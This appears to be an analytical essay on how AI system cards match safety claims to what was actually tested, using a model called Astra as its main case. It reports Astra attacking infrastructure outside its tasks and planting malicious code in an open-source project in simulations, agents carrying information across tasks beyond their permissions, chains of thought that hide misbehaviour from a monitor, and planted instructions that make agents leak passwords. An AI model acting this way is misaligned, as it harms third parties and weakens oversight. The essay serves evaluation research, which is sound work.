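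Feakins and colleagues also object to safety cases that developers build only at release, after testing has found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of design decisions made throughout its development, and passing its tests is only part of the case for its safety. Readers of a system card should therefore look for what the developer did to make the model safe, as well as good test scores.

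### Five claims about Astra

The last claim in this table concerns dots, always-on agents that OpenAI built on Astra and added to the card on September 29.

| Claim | Unit tested | Unit the claim is about | Step between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding it | Weights, in a strong scaffold | Weights, with the right tools | Argued |
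| Astra is below the Critical level in biology | Weights, including a helpful-only version | Weights | Argued, with provisional thresholds |
| Astra resists jailbreaks much better than Sol | Weights with refusal training but no classifiers | Weights | Argued, but the test favours Astra |
| Astra is better aligned than Sol | Mainly simulated agents, including an internal coding agent | The model wherever people use it | Partly argued |
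| Dots have the same level of biological capability as Astra | Weights | Product | Assumed |

The cybersecurity claim needs the least argument, because a successful attack proves that the model can attack. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke through a browser's protections in 29 hours, but that build turned out to lack some of them. Breaking through the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Two targets are weak evidence for the word "many", but overestimating the model's abilities here leads OpenAI to add safeguards.

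The biology claim is harder to support because it depends on Astra failing tests. Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold on all four prediction tasks. On the task of predicting which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. These tasks are safer stand-ins for designing a dangerous pathogen, and OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary. The low scores would not support the claim if a model could help with the design while predicting these results badly, or if a better scaffold raised the scores.

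Astra probably resists jailbreaks better than Sol, but by less than their scores on one set of biology attacks suggest. Astra safely refused 97.3% of the attacks and Sol only 5.8%, but OpenAI had generated them with models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Suppose two equally robust models each fall for 10% of attacks, independently of each other. If testers keep only the attacks that beat the first model, the first will refuse none of them and the second about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' scores don't represent ordinary traffic. The improvement is probably real because Astra also did better against attackers that adapt to its answers.

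Part of the alignment claim rests on 54,218 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI had both models redo the last turn of each task with simulated tools, and a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns as seriously misaligned, against 73 of Sol's. The comparison is valid only if the monitor catches the same share of each model's bad actions. But OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' chains of thought, and it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's chains of thought reveal less about misbehaviour than Sol's.

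If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 37% of Astra's, both models would have misbehaved about 91 times. Nothing in the card shows a difference that large, and many serious actions, such as deleting data, are visible without the reasoning. Testers could check for such a difference by planting the same known misbehaviour in both models' transcripts and counting how much the monitor finds. OpenAI treats the simulation more as a signal about internal use than as a direct measure of safety for customers.

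### Two outside tests of the same model

OpenAI also gave Astra very difficult hacking tasks in which attacking infrastructure outside the task was a tempting shortcut. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets in simulations where earlier attempts had failed and an internet connection seemed to be open by accident. For example, it contributed malicious code to an open-source project that other software depends on. Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

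Both results can be right because OpenAI's test had two planted shortcuts, while the institute's had a whole simulated internet. OpenAI warns that its result of zero doesn't show Astra would respect every boundary.

The institute limits its claim to simulations, which matches what it tested, an agent whose tools another model imitated. Applying the claim to real networks means assuming that Astra would act the same way if it believed the systems were real, and the institute doesn't know whether it would. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. The institute has begun follow-up experiments on how much this affects Astra's actions, and the results could show that the assumption is wrong.

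The other outside test concerns capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real systems, compared with 34 for Sol. This confirms a large improvement, but OpenAI saw successful attacks on fully hardened targets and Irregular did not. Irregular worked without public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies that take on parts of a task. The targets also differed, so neither result refutes the other, but Irregular's doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's whole claim.

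### Four common mismatches

Refusal rates are poor evidence about open weights, because an attacker can remove the refusals. For example, the released gpt-oss model scored zero on a test about biological threats, but it scored above zero after OpenAI retrained it.

In other cases, evaluators test a pre-release version instead of the released product. Apollo Research spent three days testing what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. OpenAI doesn't explain how that version differed from the released one or how it knew the version was representative, so readers have to assume that the results apply to the released model. Rerunning part of the test on the released model would check that assumption.

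Outsiders have made a similar check on another measurement. Before the release, the UK institute estimated that an early version of Astra could, without writing out any reasoning, solve half of the competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes. The later *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts a similar quantity at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That range is wide, but it includes the institute's estimate, so it gives no sign that the early version was unrepresentative in this respect.

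Evidence from one version or model can reasonably support a claim about another if the developer explains why it applies. Anthropic relied on its earlier assessment of Fable 5 when it judged the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5. It argued that Opus 5 wasn't more capable overall and showed no new worrying alignment properties, both of which a reader can check.

Developers also use tests of a model as evidence about an agent. OpenAI partly avoided this with dots by repeating many alignment tests in the new scaffold and adding others. One new test gave dots a series of related tasks with different permissions. Moderate overreach, such as carrying information from one task into another, appeared in 8.6% of runs when five tasks separated the first and last, and in 19.7% when ten did, an increase that single-task tests would have missed.

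For dangerous capabilities, though, OpenAI refers readers back to Astra's results. This matters little in cybersecurity, where Astra already counts as Critical. In biology, Astra is below that level, and dots can work for much longer, with their own cloud computer and subagents. If those additions raised the scores on the four biology tasks, readers couldn't tell from the card.

The last mismatch occurs when a developer compares its model with rivals that it tested less thoroughly or not at all. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra the most intelligent and best-aligned model in the world, but the alignment tests in the card compare it only with OpenAI's own models. Astra may still be the best aligned, but these tests are evidence only that it improves on its predecessors. Unequal effort can also distort a comparison that includes rivals, as in the gpt-oss study, where OpenAI retrained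 only its own model.

### What researchers measure and developers publish

Research on AI ethics has also concentrated on the parts of a system. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers. Of the measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between users and outputs. Some measures fell into more than one group. The few that assessed a whole system mostly covered environmental effects such as energy use.

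Rismani and colleagues found that only 26.9% of the measures they reviewed had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. They found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Their search mostly covered papers published by August 2023 and focused on principles such as fairness and privacy, so it provides little evidence about recent tests of agents or catastrophic misuse.

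Testing a whole product doesn't necessarily reveal the cause of a fault. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes an employee who tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the situation as a crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. A tester who sees only the message and the outcome can tell that something went wrong, but not which component to fix or who controls it.

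For agents, the public often has no safety evidence to check. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents for the *2025 AI Agent Index* and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries (56%). The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 198 of 1,350 entries were missing across all subjects, which means that only about 6% of the entries outside safety were missing.

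Four of the 30 agents had their own system card. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026) reports that 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Thirteen agents had what the researchers call frontier levels of autonomy. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* lists only four of these as having published safety evaluations of the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

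Nearly all 30 agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a buyer who asks for safety evidence may receive a long and careful card about the underlying model. The buyer should ask which results came from testing the agent itself. A missing document doesn't prove that nobody tested the agent. The index also describes agents as they were at the end of 2025, before dots existed.

### Which risks each test can find

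In this table, "detected" means a good test of that unit could find the risk, and "partly" means the test could find some of the risk's causes. Products include agents that a company uses internally.

| Risk | Weights | Safeguarded system | Product | Ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a copy of the weights gets help making a pathogen | Detected | Missed | Missed | Partly |
| A customer gets the same help with a jailbreak | Partly | Detected | Partly | Partly |
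| A criminal requests ordinary-looking phishing emails | Partly | Partly | Partly | Detected, if the test includes the recipient's defences |
| Planted instructions make an agent leak passwords | Partly | Partly | Detected | Missed |
| An agent sabotages work or exceeds its permissions | Partly | Partly | Detected | Missed |
| A companion app makes a user dependent | Missed | Partly | Detected, if the test lasts long enough | Partly |
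| Someone splits a harmful job between two models | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Every available model fails the same person | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |

For example, a test of Larch's weights might show that Larch tends to obey planted instructions, but not which passwords the coding assistant can reach. To use the table on a report, a reader can cross out the columns for units that nobody tested and look for risks that no longer have a "detected" entry. A company that tested only Larch's weights and its API would have at most "partly" for a sabotaging agent and nothing for the split job.

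### When to test again

Testers should repeat the agent or product test when a system gains a new tool or permission, even if the weights haven't changed. If Larch's coding assistant gains access to email, they should plant instructions in emails and see how the assistant responds. They should also repeat the capability test if the tool could help the model do something dangerous. A search engine, for example, might give a model information that was filtered out of its training data. A new system prompt or a longer memory also calls for a new product test.

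When a developer changes a classifier, a blocking threshold or the fallback model, the old results for the safeguarded system no longer apply, though the results for the weights are still valid. Testers should repeat the attacks and count how many harmless requests the system now blocks. If users will see different answers, the product needs another test too.

A new rival model can change how much Larch adds to the total risk, even though Larch behaves the same. The developer should therefore redo the comparison with substitutes and, if the new model is capable enough to help, test the two together.

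A developer with new weights has to repeat all the tests unless it can argue, as Anthropic did for Opus 5, that an earlier result still applies. A better scaffold or a cheaper way to retrain models can also make an old test of the weights obsolete, even if the developer has changed nothing. Somebody has to watch for those advances after release, particularly for weights that are already public.

Developers could make these checks easier by listing, beside each claim in a system card, the changes that would make it out of date. An engineer who later gives an agent access to email may never have read the card, so the list should also name the person to tell.
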